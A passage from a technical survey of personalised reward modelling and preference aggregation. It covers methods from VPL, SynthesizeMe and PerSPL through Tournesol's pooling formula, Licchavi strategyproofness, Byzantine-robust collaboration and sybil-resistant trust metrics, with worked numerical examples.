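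Variational reward factorization returns to weighted sums of shared scoring functions but keeps the encoder. Each comparison yields an estimate of the user's position in a space of preferences, and a variance for that estimate. The method combines the estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one comparison puts the user at 1 with a variance of 1, and another puts them at 4 with a variance of 0.5, the second gets twice the weight, so the combined estimate is 3 with a variance of 1/3. Each shared scoring function also has a position and a variance in this space, and the user's weights are largest for the functions nearest to them. Training gives less weight to comparisons on which the relevant functions disagree.

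Lee and colleagues want the method to be less certain about users with varied tastes than about consistent ones. The formula for the combined variance does not do this by itself, because two comparisons that place a user at −4 and 4 reduce the variance as much as two that agree. The conflict is reflected only indirectly, if the combined estimate falls between several scoring functions and the weights spread across them.

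### Learning where to start

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the fitting step but try to make a very short one sufficient. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, also uses weighted sums of shared scoring functions, but adds a carefully chosen set of starting weights shared by all new users.

The training procedure simulates the arrival of new users. It splits each training user's comparisons into 10% and 90%. Starting from the shared weights, it takes one small step towards weights that fit the 10%, then checks how well the result predicts the 90%. It then adjusts the starting weights and the scoring functions so that the same step would have worked better. The resulting starting weights are chosen to adapt well to a little data, so they may not be the best ones for an average user.

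Cai and colleagues also give more influence to users whose choices the model still predicts badly after adapting to them, so that training does not neglect unusual people. The aim is fair, but people who answer at random are also hard to predict, so they would gain influence too.

The method uses only two scoring functions, and the researchers found that adding more brought no noticeable improvement. Doubling both of a user's weights does not change how they rank any pair of answers, so users' rankings can differ along only one dimension, the balance between the two weights. This is a very limited description of a person. The lack of improvement from more functions suggests either that the datasets contain few comparisons per user or that the users' tastes did not differ in many detectable ways.

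### Describing users in words

The personal part of a model can also be text. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a description of each user, called a persona. This is difficult because a choice between two answers does not reveal the reason for it.

SynthesizeMe generates and tests hypotheses about why a user prefers some answers to others. Given a pair of answers, a language model predicts which one the user preferred and explains why. The method discards the explanations that came with wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts held-out comparisons. The language model then turns these explanations into a persona. The method uses similar trials to select the user's most informative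 past choices. A language model then predicts new choices from the persona and these examples.

Users can read and correct a persona, unlike a list of weights, and developers can move it from one language model to another. It is less certain that a persona describes the right person. Users in one of the datasets had said in a sentence or two what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. Personas from the largest model they tested matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 46–47% when personas were paired with users at random. Much of the personas' content would apparently have suited almost anyone.

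A simpler approach, called *in-context* adaptation, is to put a user's past choices in the prompt and let the language model infer their preferences. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, two leading language models of 2024 did no better than chance when given ten past choices this way. However, those users cared about unusual features, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary tastes.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study the limits of in-context adaptation mathematically. They assume that the features are known and shared by everyone, but that the weight each person gives them is unknown. They analyse a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a single simplified layer. It estimates a user's weights by averaging their past choices and applying a fixed multiplication learned in training.

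An example with one feature shows why this fails. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by one unit of the feature. A user with a weight of 1 chooses the answer with more of it 73% of the time, and a user with a weight of 3 does so 95% of the time. If each such choice counts as +1 and the opposite choice as −1, their averages are 0.46 and 0.91. The second user's weight is three times as large, but their average is only about twice as large. If the network multiplies each average by 2.16, which is right for the first user, it gives the second a weight of 1.96 and predicts 88% instead of 95%. More comparisons do not help, because the averages are already exact. With several features, the distortion can also change which answer the network predicts a user will prefer.

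Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose. Quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences, so response times show how strong a preference is, which a choice alone does not. They prove that using response times removes the lasting error in their setting. But they overstate the problem when they call adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures", because the proof covers only the simplified network. Logistic regression on the same choices and the same known features would eventually recover the right weights, provided that users follow the Bradley-Terry model and see sufficiently varied pairs.

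### Adding answers nobody has rated

Users make few comparisons, but a chatbot can write as many answers as a developer wants. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each user's comparisons with a large stock of unrated answers. It first trains personal scores, as weighted sums of shared functions, on the comparisons alone. For each user, it then fits a curve that converts an answer's score into the probability that the user would have chosen it. It uses the curve to label answers from the stock as ones the user would like or dislike, leaving out uncertain cases, so the same answer can get different labels for different users. Finally, it retrains the model from scratch on the real comparisons and these guesses together, and repeats the process.

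Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, which creates a problem for this method. Suppose a user's preferred and rejected answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another prompt score 1 and 0. The model has ranked both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far higher than the preferred answer to the second, so no single threshold can separate liked answers from disliked ones. PerSPL therefore penalises pairs whose average score is far from zero, which pushes both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

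The unrated answers contain no information about a new user, so the system still has only that user's own comparisons to learn from. If it infers the wrong preferences from them, it may then train on its own mistakes.

### Making a voting rule depend on the user

All these methods compute a score for each answer. Heymann's *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (2025) instead adapts a voting rule to the user's context. It builds on the *maximal lottery*, which chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would, on average, win a majority against the choice. If one option beats every other in head-to-head votes, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier example where 51 of 100 raters put X first, a Bradley-Terry model ranks Y first, but a maximal lottery chooses X.

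A simple procedure with an urn approximates this lottery. Each ball in the urn carries the name of an option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, and both balls go back into the urn carrying that option's name. Occasionally a ball gets a random new name. Over many rounds, each option's share of wins comes close to its probability in a maximal lottery.

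Heymann's version lets the lottery vary with the user's circumstances. If the system already knows those circumstances, a new user doesn't have to compare any options. But the result then reflects what similar people want, and the user may be an exception.

The table sets out what each method shares, what it keeps for each person and how much it asks of a new user.

| Method | Shared by everyone | Personal | Comparisons from a new user |
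|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model, Barreto and colleagues | Features | Weights | 10–90 in the main tests |
| VPL, as Barreto and colleagues describe it | Encoder and reward model | Latent variable | 2–8 |
| Variational reward factorization, Lee and colleagues | Encoder and scoring functions | Position, variance and weights | A small set, with no refitting |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Cai and colleagues | Two scoring functions and starting weights | Two adjusted weights | 50 in a test on summaries of Reddit posts |
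| SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues | Language model and instructions for writing personas | Persona and chosen examples | Often 5–15 |
| In-context adaptation, Sun and colleagues | Features and transformer | Past choices, with response times | A small set, with no refitting |
| PerSPL, Xu and colleagues | Scoring functions and unrated answers | Weights and conversion curve | 12 in a test on Chatbot Arena |
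| Adaptive preference aggregation, Heymann | Other people's votes | The user's context | Possibly none |

### Criteria missing from the pool

None of these methods builds a model from one person's ratings alone. The reward-feature model can represent a new user only in terms of features that it learned from the original raters. For example, a blind user may have a screen reader that cannot cope with tables. If none of the raters had this difficulty, their ratings would not have taught the model a feature that detects tables. Two answers that differ only in whether they use a table then have the same features, and the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred whatever the user's weights are, so comparing more such pairs has no effect.

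The model may also be wrong about why a user prefers some answers. Suppose a user dislikes tables. If answers with tables tend to be long, and length is one of the features, the system will infer from the user's choices that they dislike long answers. It will then show them short answers, including ones with tables.

Small pools of raters will miss many criteria of this kind. If one person in a thousand holds a particular criterion, a pool of 60 raters has a 6% chance of including anyone who holds it. To test what happens when new users differ from the raters, Barreto and colleagues varied how much the raters agreed with one another while keeping the new users the same. A mismatch reduced the reward-feature model's accuracy much less than the shared model's. But the raters and the new users still cared about the same 13 features, so the test did not include anyone with a criterion of their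 own.

Variational reward factorization and PerSPL further require each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so every personal score is a weighted average of the shared scoring functions. If all of these functions reward a friendly tone, no weighted average can represent someone who finds it irritating. The reward-feature model can give such a person a negative weight for tone, provided it has learned a tone feature from the raters' choices.

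Written personas depend less on the pool of raters. A language model may infer that a user has trouble with tables even if no rater did, because its training text covers screen readers. But SynthesizeMe keeps an explanation only if it helps predict the user's other choices, so it may drop an unusual criterion that matters in only one of the user's five to fifteen comparisons.

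## The case for a personal score pulled towards a shared one

A system could give new users the shared score and switch each of them to a personal score once they had rated enough. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, the shared model was more accurate after five comparisons and the personal model after ten, so the switch would come somewhere in between. Partial pooling makes the change gradual, relying mostly on the shared score at first and increasingly on the user's own ratings as they accumulate.

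### Why borrowing helps

In the simplest case, the personal estimate is a weighted average:

personal estimate = (1 − λ) × the user's own average + λ × the shared average

The weight λ is the *collaboration level*. At 0 the system ignores other people, and at 1 it gives everyone the shared average. The best level balances two sources of error: the user's own average is noisy, and the shared average describes other people. Suppose a user's ratings scatter around their true opinion with a standard deviation of 15, and true opinions scatter around the shared average with a standard deviation of 2. The variances are the squares of these, 225 and 4. Averaging *m* ratings reduces the noise variance to 225/*m*, and the weight with the smallest expected squared error is

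λ = (225/*m*) / (225/*m* + 4)

The table compares the expected squared errors, assuming that everyone is honest and that the system knows the shared average exactly.

| Ratings from the user | Own average only | Shared average only | Best mixture | λ in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

The mixture always does better than either average alone. It helps most when the two sources of error are about equal. Here that happens at 56 ratings, where the mixture halves the error.

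Charles Stein proved in 1956 that borrowing can help even when the people have nothing to do with one another. Take three or more unknown quantities and one noisy measurement of each, with the same known amount of normally distributed noise. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein showed that another rule has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true quantities are. In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple rule of this kind, which pulls all the estimates towards a common point. If that point is the average of the measurements, the rule needs at least four quantities. It multiplies each measurement's distance from the average by

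1 − (*k* − 3)*s*² / *S*

where *k* is the number of quantities, *s*² is the noise variance and *S* is the sum of the squared distances from the average.

Suppose eight users' own averages are 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 7 and 9, each with a noise variance of 4. The overall average is 5, the squared distances from it add up to 40, and the multiplier is 1 − (5 × 4)/40 = 0.5. The rule therefore halves every distance and gives 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7. This works because noise spreads measurements out, so the extreme ones tend to be further from the overall average than their true values are.

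Statisticians call this Stein's paradox, and Hoang and colleagues cite it as a reason not to compute Tournesol's personal scores from individual ratings alone. But the guarantee applies only to the total error across all users. If the user at 9 really holds an opinion of 9, moving the estimate to 7 makes it less accurate for that user.

### Tournesol's 2021 formula

Tournesol's 2021 software applied partial pooling to comparisons. It chose all the personal and shared scores together, to make this total as small as possible:

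Σ misfit(θ_nv − θ_nw, *r*) + *c* × Σ *w*_nv |θ_nv − ρ_v| + *c*ν × Σ ρ_v²

Here θ_nv is user *n*'s personal score for video *v*, ρ_v is the video's shared score, and *r* is where the user set the slider when comparing *v* with another video *w*.

The first term measures how badly the personal scores fit the user's comparisons. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and it is small when the video the user preferred has a much higher personal score. In this version of the model, a slider left in the middle added the same misfit whatever the scores were, so it did not affect them, although the user presumably meant that the two videos were about equally good.

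The second term pulls each personal score and the corresponding shared score towards each other. Because it uses the absolute difference, the pull has the same strength, set by the constant *c*, however far apart the two scores are. Hoang and colleagues interpret 1/*c* as roughly how far they expect a person's score to lie from the shared one, so *c* should be smaller when people disagree more. They set *c* to 1.

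The weight *w*_nv is *R*/(3 + *R*), where *R* is the number of comparisons user *n* has made that involve video *v*. It is a quarter after one comparison, a half after three and three quarters after nine. The pull gets stronger as *R* grows, but never exceeds *c*. Every comparison also adds evidence to the first term, which has no such limit, so the pull matters less and less.

The pull's effect fades quickly as the user makes more comparisons. When the total is at its minimum, the evidence about a video must balance the pull on it. With *c* = 1 and sliders pushed all the way to one end, the model's predicted win rate for a video, averaged over the user's comparisons, can therefore differ from the actual win rate by at most 1/(3 + *R*). This limit is 25 percentage points after one comparison, 10 after seven and 1 after 97. If a user has made only one comparison, preferring A to B, the plain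 Bradley-Terry model puts an infinite gap between A and B. The pull reduces that gap to about 1.1 if the two videos have equal shared scores, which corresponds to a 75% chance of preferring A.

The third term pulls the shared scores towards zero and, like its counterpart in Solidago, limits how much a few contributors can affect the score of a video that nobody else has rated. Its strength depends on ν, which Tournesol also set to 1. At that setting, a lone contributor can never lift a video's shared score above 0.5, or above 0.125 after a single comparison. When a video has many active contributors, the third term hardly matters and the shared score is essentially the median of their personal scores. Hoang and colleagues therefore planned to lower ν as the platform grew.

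For users without a verified email address, the formula pulled their personal scores towards the shared scores without their scores affecting the shared ones. These users could therefore benefit from the pooled judgments without being able to corrupt them.

The formula could not determine a personal score for videos a user had never compared, because both *R* and the pull are zero for those videos. Hoang and colleagues listed predicting these scores, perhaps from a video's channel or captions, as future work. Until then, partial pooling could correct a user's scores for videos they had already watched, but could not recommend new ones according to their taste.

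By late 2022, Tournesol had abandoned the joint calculation. It fitted each user's scores separately and pulled them towards zero instead of towards the shared scores, and Solidago kept this method. Hoang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that attackers are no concern at this step, because each contributor controls all the data that go into it. Other people's ratings affect the result only later, when the software puts everyone's scores on a common scale.

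This separation can make personal scores less accurate. If a user has made one lukewarm comparison involving a video that hundreds of others admire, their personal score for it ends up near zero, although the others' opinion would probably have been a better guess.

Some pull was still essential. At first Tournesol gave the pull towards zero a weight of 0.01, and videos that a contributor had rarely compared often topped that person's list by chance. Hoang and colleagues then measured the variance of the noise in contributors' comparisons against the variance of their scores. The ratio was between 0.6 and 1.5 on all ten criteria, so there was about as much noise as real difference. They raised the weight to 1, and contributors seemed to trust the results more.

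### One person, at most one unit of force

The constant pull in the 2021 formula comes from Licchavi, a framework that takes its name from an ancient Indian clan with an early form of democracy. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproof Learning*, set it out for models of any kind, where a model is a list of numbers such as video scores or the weights of a neural network. Every user has a personal model, and there is one shared model. Licchavi minimises the misfit of the personal models plus a penalty for the gaps between personal and shared models. For a gap of *z* in one of the numbers, the penalty is proportional to

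√(δ² + *z*²)

For large gaps this penalty is almost the same as the absolute value, but it is smooth at zero, which makes the minimum easier to find. The user pulls on that number in the shared model with a force of *z*/√(δ² + *z*²) units, which is always less than 1. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this principle "one person, (at most) one unit force vote". With a squared penalty, the force grows in proportion to the gap, so a user with an extreme model can drag the shared one a long way.

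The constant δ shrinks as a user supplies more data. In the paper's experiment it is 10/√(1 + number of answers), so it is 5 after 3 answers and 1 after 99. With a gap of 1, a user with 3 answers pulls with 0.20 units of force and a user with 99 answers pulls with 0.71. Users who have given few answers therefore have less influence, which makes sense because the system knows less about what they want.

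The cap also protects personal models. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a user who honestly answers enough questions gets a personal model as close as they like to their true preferences, whatever anyone else reports. As in Tournesol's formula, this is because the user's evidence keeps growing and the pull of the shared model does not. The proof assumes that enough honest answers would reveal the user's preferences on their own, which holds for common methods such as linear and logistic regression under mild conditions. A user who has just joined has very little of this protection because they have answered few questions.

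A strategic rater in this framework may want to move the shared model, for example to change the moderation rules for a whole site, or a particular person's model, for example to make a relative's feed recommend the rater's favourite politician. The rater cannot edit the relative's data, but can shift the shared model, which then pulls on the relative's personal model. Farhadkhani and colleagues define strategyproofness separately for each aim. They also define an approximate version, α-strategyproofness, in which lying can reduce the distance between the outcome and the rater's ideal by a factor of at most 1 + α. With α = 0.5, a rater who would end up 3 points from their ideal by being honest cannot get closer than 2 points by lying.

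Their first theorem shows that Licchavi does not guarantee α-strategyproofness in general, however large α is, for either aim. The problem arises when other users' data link two numbers in the model. Suppose the shared model has one weight for length and one for jargon, and pushing either moves the other 90% as far in the same direction. A rater wants much longer answers and slightly less jargon. If they are honest, they push length up and jargon down with equal force, and the pushes nearly cancel, so length rises by only 0.1 units. If they pretend to want more jargon, the pushes reinforce each other and length rises by 1.9 units. The rater gets more jargon than they wanted but is better off overall because they care more about length.

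By the second theorem, Licchavi is fully strategyproof for both aims if each user's misfit splits into separate parts, one for each number in the model, and enough honest answers reveal the user's preferences. Each number can then be fitted separately, and a rater gains nothing by misreporting, much as with a median.

Comparisons do not split in this way, because each one concerns the difference between two videos' scores. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't quite apply to Tournesol, but they hope that capping each contributor's force still gives reasonable protection.

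A third theorem applies when there are many users. One person can then move the shared model only slightly, and over such a small range a quadratic function approximates the combined effect of everyone else. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that Licchavi is α-strategyproof against a quadratic function, for a value of α that depends on how strongly the numbers are tied together, but they leave the precise justification of the approximation to future work. They also suggest redefining the numbers for each user so that the ties disappear, and leave open how to compute this efficiently.

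All three theorems assume one strategic person with one account who wants the outcome to be as close as possible to their own ideal. They do not cover coalitions or fake-account attacks.

The paper's experiment tests only whether the cap makes the models less accurate. Farhadkhani and colleagues took about 20 million tweets by 100 users from the time of the 2016 US presidential election and adapted a small language model to each user. They measured how often the next word in a tweet was among the model's top three predictions. Licchavi improved this rate about as much as a squared penalty did, so the cap seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Nobody in the experiment misreported anything, so it gives no evidence about how strategic users behave.

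### How much to borrow when some raters are hostile

Capping each rater's influence limits the damage attackers can do, but a user still has to decide how much to rely on a pool that includes attackers. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024) calculate the best level of collaboration in this situation in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*. They study federated learning, in which many participants train models together without sharing their raw data, but the same mathematics applies to raters.

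They begin with the weighted average from the start of this section and replace the shared average, which attackers could corrupt, with a robust estimate of it. The best level is then

λ* = *v* / [(1 + κ)*v* + *D*² + κΔ²], where *v* = (1 − 1/(*n* − *f*)) × σ²/*m*

- *n* is the number of raters and *f* the number who are Byzantine, so *n* − *f* are honest.
- *m* is the number of ratings each honest rater has given, and σ² is the variance of a single rating around that person's true opinion. This makes *v* the noise in the user's own average, with a small correction because the user also contributes to the shared average.
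- *D* is the distance between the user's true opinion and the average true opinion of honest raters. Δ² is the average of *D*² over all honest raters.
- κ (kappa) measures how well the robust estimate resists attack. Its squared distance from the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest raters' own averages. The best methods achieve a κ of about the same size as *f*/*n*.

More noise in the user's own ratings raises λ*, while more disagreement and more attackers lower it. For a user at a typical distance from the average, *D*² equals Δ², so λ* simplifies to the best level without attackers divided by 1 + κ.

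In the paper's default settings, 100 of 600 raters are adversarial, σ is 15 and true opinions have a standard deviation of 2. With an illustrative κ of 0.2, the best level is about 0.80 for a user with 2 ratings, 0.61 with 20 and 0.18 with 200. Without attackers, it would be 0.97, 0.74 and 0.22. Allouah and colleagues set κ to *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is 0.25 here and gives levels of 0.77, 0.59 and 0.18. The level never exceeds 1/(1 + κ), or 0.83 with κ = 0.2, however noisy a user's own ratings are, so even someone with almost no information of their own should not rely entirely on a pool that contains attackers.

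The formula minimises an upper bound on the expected squared error, not the error itself. Allouah and colleagues derive the bound by splitting the error into noise, the user's distance from the average and the damage done by attackers, then applying an inequality that can overstate the total by a factor of three, as it does when λ is 0. The level that minimises the bound may therefore differ from the best one. The formula also assumes that every honest rater has given the same number of ratings, which is far from true on a site like Tournesol.

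They checked the formula in a simulation, varying one setting at a time from its default. The attackers sent values with the opposite sign, which is called *sign flipping*. The robust estimate averaged each value with its nearest neighbours, then took a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values. The best level in the simulation followed much the same pattern as the formula. It was close to 1 when everyone had the same true opinion. It rose as ratings became noisier, but with 100 attackers it never reached 1. With 150 attackers, choosing the best level halved the error compared with using only one's own ratings.

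For classification, where a model learns to sort examples into two classes, their approximate result has a threshold:

λ* ≈ [√(*p*/*m*) − Φ] / [(*f*/*n*) × *G*²], limited to between 0 and 1

Here *p* measures the model's complexity, *m* is the number of examples each participant has, Φ is how much the user's data differ from the average participant's, and *G*² is how much honest participants disagree about how to adjust the model. If Φ is greater than √(*p*/*m*), the best level is zero and the user should learn alone. This is likely when the task is simple or the user has plenty of data. The formula leaves out constants, so it gives the direction of each quantity's effect but not a usable number.

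The paper also tests collaboration on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 20 participants who each trained an image-recognition network. When participants had few images and 3 or 6 of the 20 were adversarial, an intermediate level of collaboration gave the best accuracy. With 9 adversaries, accuracy under full collaboration fell below 50% despite the robust averaging, and collaborating less helped substantially. An intermediate level also worked best in a test on detecting phishing websites with 3 adversaries present. When participants had more data of their own, it took fewer adversaries for learning alone to become competitive.

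These experiments support the general pattern but are a mild test of disagreement. Participants differed in which digits they saw most often, but they all agreed on how to label each digit. People with different tastes would label the same item differently, and collaboration could then help them much less.

### Users far from the average

To use λ*, an operator would need to know the share of attackers and each user's distance from the average, but nobody knows either of these.

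A wrong guess about the number of attackers often does little harm, but guessing too low is dangerous when there are many. If an operator prepares for 100 attackers among 600 raters and there are none, a typical user with 20 ratings gets a level of 0.61 instead of 0.74, which raises their expected squared error from 3.0 to 3.2. If there are 250 attackers, *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) rises to 2.5 and the best level falls to 0.21. A level of 0.61 could then leave the typical user worse off than with their own ratings alone. An operator can't rule this out without some check on raters' identities.

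The user's distance from the average is harder to measure, because that would require knowing the true opinion that the system is trying to estimate. The operator can instead estimate how much people differ in general and use the same level for everyone with the same number of ratings. This suits typical users but not unusual ones. For example, a user with 20 ratings might have a true opinion 6 points from the average, three times the typical distance. With κ = 0.2, the best level for this user would be 0.22. The level used for everyone with 20 ratings, 0.61, would move their estimate 3.7 points towards everyone else's view on average. Their expected squared error would be about 15 even without an attack, compared with 11.3 if the system used only their own ratings.

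If opinions follow a bell curve, only about 1% of users are far enough from the average to lose out in this way. But opinions may form clusters. Suppose that 95% of users share one opinion and the other 5% share another, like the French and Breton speakers in the earlier example. If the overall standard deviation is still 2, the operator chooses the same level of 0.61. Each member of the minority is now 8.7 points from the average, and their expected squared error is about 30, nearly three times what it would be if their scores were not pulled towards the average. The average error across all users still falls, but Stein's result does not guarantee an improvement for each user.

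These users are also hard to identify and exempt. With 20 ratings, a user's own average has a standard error of 3.4 points, so many people look unusual by chance. If true opinions follow a bell curve, users whose ratings average 6 points from the shared average have true opinions only 1.6 points from it on average. Pulling their scores towards the shared average is right for most of them but wrong for the few who really are different, and only more ratings can distinguish the two groups.

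The form of the pull also affects how far each person's score moves. In a weighted average, the shift is proportional to the distance between the personal and shared scores, so the scores of people with the most unusual views move the most. A pull of constant force, as in Tournesol's 2021 formula, moves everyone's score by at most a fixed amount for a given quantity of evidence. It therefore preserves extreme views better, although the limit can still be large when ratings are noisy.

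Minorities would do better if the system pulled their scores towards those of people like themselves. For a Breton speaker, the average score among other Breton speakers is an excellent starting point, and relying heavily on it would do no harm. But a 5% minority of 500 honest raters has only 25 members, so an attacker who could join the group would need 26 fake accounts to outnumber them.

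## The case for letting each person choose whose judgments count

Fake accounts could outnumber the 25 Breton speakers because the system used people's ratings to infer who belonged to the group. A user could instead name the people whose judgments should count, and the system would personalise the ranking with that list rather than a model of the user's taste. If a Breton speaker picks ten acquaintances, a thousand accounts that rate like Breton speakers will not affect that user's ranking unless one of the ten trusts them.

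DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008), in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that trust has to be personal. They distinguish trust, one person's estimate of another, from trustworthiness, the quality being estimated. They reject the common assumption that everyone with the same information would trust the same people, which they call the "single worldview fallacy". Their counterexample is a man who will never trust his mother-in-law as much as his wife does, however well he knows her, because she treats her daughter differently. An average of the couple's opinions would therefore suit neither of them.

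Another goal in the paper is for trust to be *non-exploitable*, meaning that each person controls how much trust they give, however many others collude. If ten car dealers praise the same car, a buyer who trusts none of them has no more reason to buy it than if only one had praised it. A shared score cannot give everyone this control, because it is the same for people who trust the dealers and people who don't.

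In *Controversial Users Demand Local Trust Metrics*, Massa and Avesani (2005) looked for such disagreements on Epinions, a product-review site where users recorded which reviewers they trusted and distrusted. They found a significant group of reviewers whom many people trusted and many others distrusted. As in the 51/49 example, any single verdict on such a reviewer is wrong for many people, but predictions based on each person's own trust links could be right for everyone.

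### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied rules that turn a network of trust links into a reputation score for each account. A rule is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on whose accounts they are. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is an example. Cheng and Friedman proved that under any symmetric rule, except trivial ones that give everyone the same score, an attacker can sometimes use fake accounts to catch up with an account that used to rank higher.

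The proof relies on an attacker's ability to copy the whole network. Suppose Alice, Carol and Mallory all trust Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Carol trusts Mallory. If the rule counts incoming links, Bob scores 3 and Mallory scores 1. Mallory now opens three fake accounts, Alice 2, Bob 2 and Carol 2, which link to one another and to Mallory as the originals do. Mallory also links to Bob 2, who then scores 3, like Bob. No honest user has to cooperate, because every new link starts from an account that Mallory controls.

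The same attack works on any symmetric rule. Swapping each original account with its copy, while leaving Mallory in place, produces the same network. The rule must therefore give Bob and Bob 2 the same score, so one of Mallory's accounts now ties with an account that used to outscore Mallory. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) also gives a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker can add only one account.

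The argument fails if the rule ranks accounts from Alice's standpoint, because swapping the accounts would replace Alice with Alice 2, and the rule treats the two differently. Suppose it ranks accounts by the number of links on the shortest path from Alice. Bob is one link away, Carol two and Mallory three. Every path from Alice to a fake account passes through Mallory, so Bob 2 is four links away and Carol 2 is five. No path leads to Alice 2. Opening more accounts can't bring Mallory closer to Alice. Mallory also can't push Bob or Carol down the ranking, because the shortest paths to them don't pass through Mallory.

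The theorem does not rule out every shared ranking. Tournesol's trust scores are not symmetric, because they start from accounts with verified email addresses. But everyone shares the same list of accepted email domains, so a user who distrusts one cannot remove it.

### Personal rules that still fail

Personalising a rule is not enough to make it safe. Altman and Tennenholtz (2010), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Personalized Ranking Systems*, describe a personalised version of PageRank based on a random walk along trust links. At each step, the walker returns to the user with a fixed probability and otherwise follows a random link. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

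Suppose Alice trusts Bob and Mallory, Bob trusts Alice, and Mallory trusts Bob. If the walker has a 20% chance of returning to Alice at each step, Bob scores 34% and Mallory 19%. Mallory then stops trusting Bob and opens one fake account. Mallory and the fake account trust only each other, so a walker that reaches Mallory moves back and forth between them until it returns to Alice. Mallory's score rises to 33% and Bob's falls to 12%. Alice scores 29%, so Mallory ranks above her in her own ranking. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack, in which the attacker and one fake account have very strong links to each other.

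The *max-flow* rule does better. It treats each trust link as a pipe with a limited capacity and scores an account by the greatest flow that can reach it from the user. Fake accounts cannot raise Mallory's score, because any flow that reaches them has already passed through Mallory. But Mallory can still overtake a rival by cutting a link. If Alice's links have a capacity of 2 to Mallory and 1 to Bob, and Mallory's link to Bob has a capacity of 2, then Bob scores 3 and Mallory 2. When Mallory cuts the link to Bob, Bob's score falls to 1 and Mallory's stays at 2.

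| Rule | Standpoint | Can an attacker raise their own score? | Can an attacker overtake a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Nobody's | Yes | Yes |
| Personalised PageRank | One user's | Yes | Yes |
| Max-flow | One user's | No | Yes |
| Shortest path | One user's | No | No |

The two guarantees for the shortest-path rule apply to one account at a time, but a rating system adds up many people's votes. Suppose Alice's link to Mallory has a capacity of 2, and Mallory links to 1,000 fake accounts, each link also with a capacity of 2. The max-flow rule calculates the flow to each account separately, so every fake account scores 2. If votes are weighted by score, the fake accounts have a combined weight of 2,000.

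Stannat and colleagues measure the benefit of such an attack as the attacker's combined score divided by the score that one merged account would have, which is 2 here. Under max-flow, this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds accounts. The shortest-path rule has a similar weakness if every reachable account gets a vote. An operator can avoid the problem by calculating a single flow from Alice to all the raters, so that Mallory's accounts share a capacity of 2.

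### The price of ignoring extra support

Altman and Tennenholtz ask which personal rules satisfy four conditions:

- Each user comes first in their own ranking.
- Accounts with higher-ranked supporters rank higher.
- The order of two accounts depends only on how their supporters' ranks compare.
- Nobody gains by misreporting whom they trust or by opening fake accounts.

They identify all the rules that satisfy the four conditions, and show that none of the conditions is redundant.

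Under the strictest reading of the second condition, an extra supporter always lifts an account above an otherwise identical one. This contradicts the fourth condition, because if Mallory and Bob have the same supporters, Mallory can move ahead of Bob by opening a fake account and using it as an extra supporter.

A weaker version of the condition requires one account to rank strictly above another only when each supporter of the lower account can be paired with a higher-ranked supporter of the higher one. The shortest-path rule satisfies this version and the other three conditions, but it ignores how many people support an account. If one of Alice's friends vouches for Carol and fifty vouch for Dan, Carol and Dan tie because both are two links away from Alice. Most people would consider fifty friends better evidence than one, at least if the friends formed their opinions independently.

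### From trusted people to recommendations

Once a user has chosen whom to trust, a system still has to turn those people's opinions into recommendations. In *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, Andersen, Borgs and colleagues also study this problem with axioms. They propose five and show that no system can satisfy all of them, although any four can be satisfied together. Under one way of weakening the axioms, only one system satisfies them, and it uses random walks. The system follows trust links at random from the user until it reaches someone with an opinion on the item, and recommends the item if such walks usually end at someone who likes it.

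In *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000) adapted Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to collaborative filtering. Under Arrow's theorem, no voting rule for three or more options can meet a few mild-looking conditions unless one voter always gets their way. Their version requires that the system work for any set of ratings, follow unanimous preferences, predict the order of two items from the ratings of those two items alone, and give the same results if one person's rating scale changes. The only systems that satisfy all four conditions copy the preferences of a single other user.

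The third condition contributes most to the theorem's result and is also the least reasonable, because it excludes the evidence that collaborative filtering relies on, which is how far people agree about other items. The fourth condition is easier to defend because people use scales differently, but it prevents the system from comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Mehestan, the scaling algorithm from Tournesol's research, shows that a system can put people on a common scale if they have rated some of the same items. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for copying one neighbour, but it does show how much a system must give up to combine several.

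Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2020), in *Tailored Recommendations*, drop the third condition and reach a less restrictive result. They require a recommendation to respect every preference the user has already expressed (the *acceptance principle*) and to rank one item above another if all the other raters prefer it (the *Pareto principle*). In their main example, the user has rated three of five items and two other people have rated all five.

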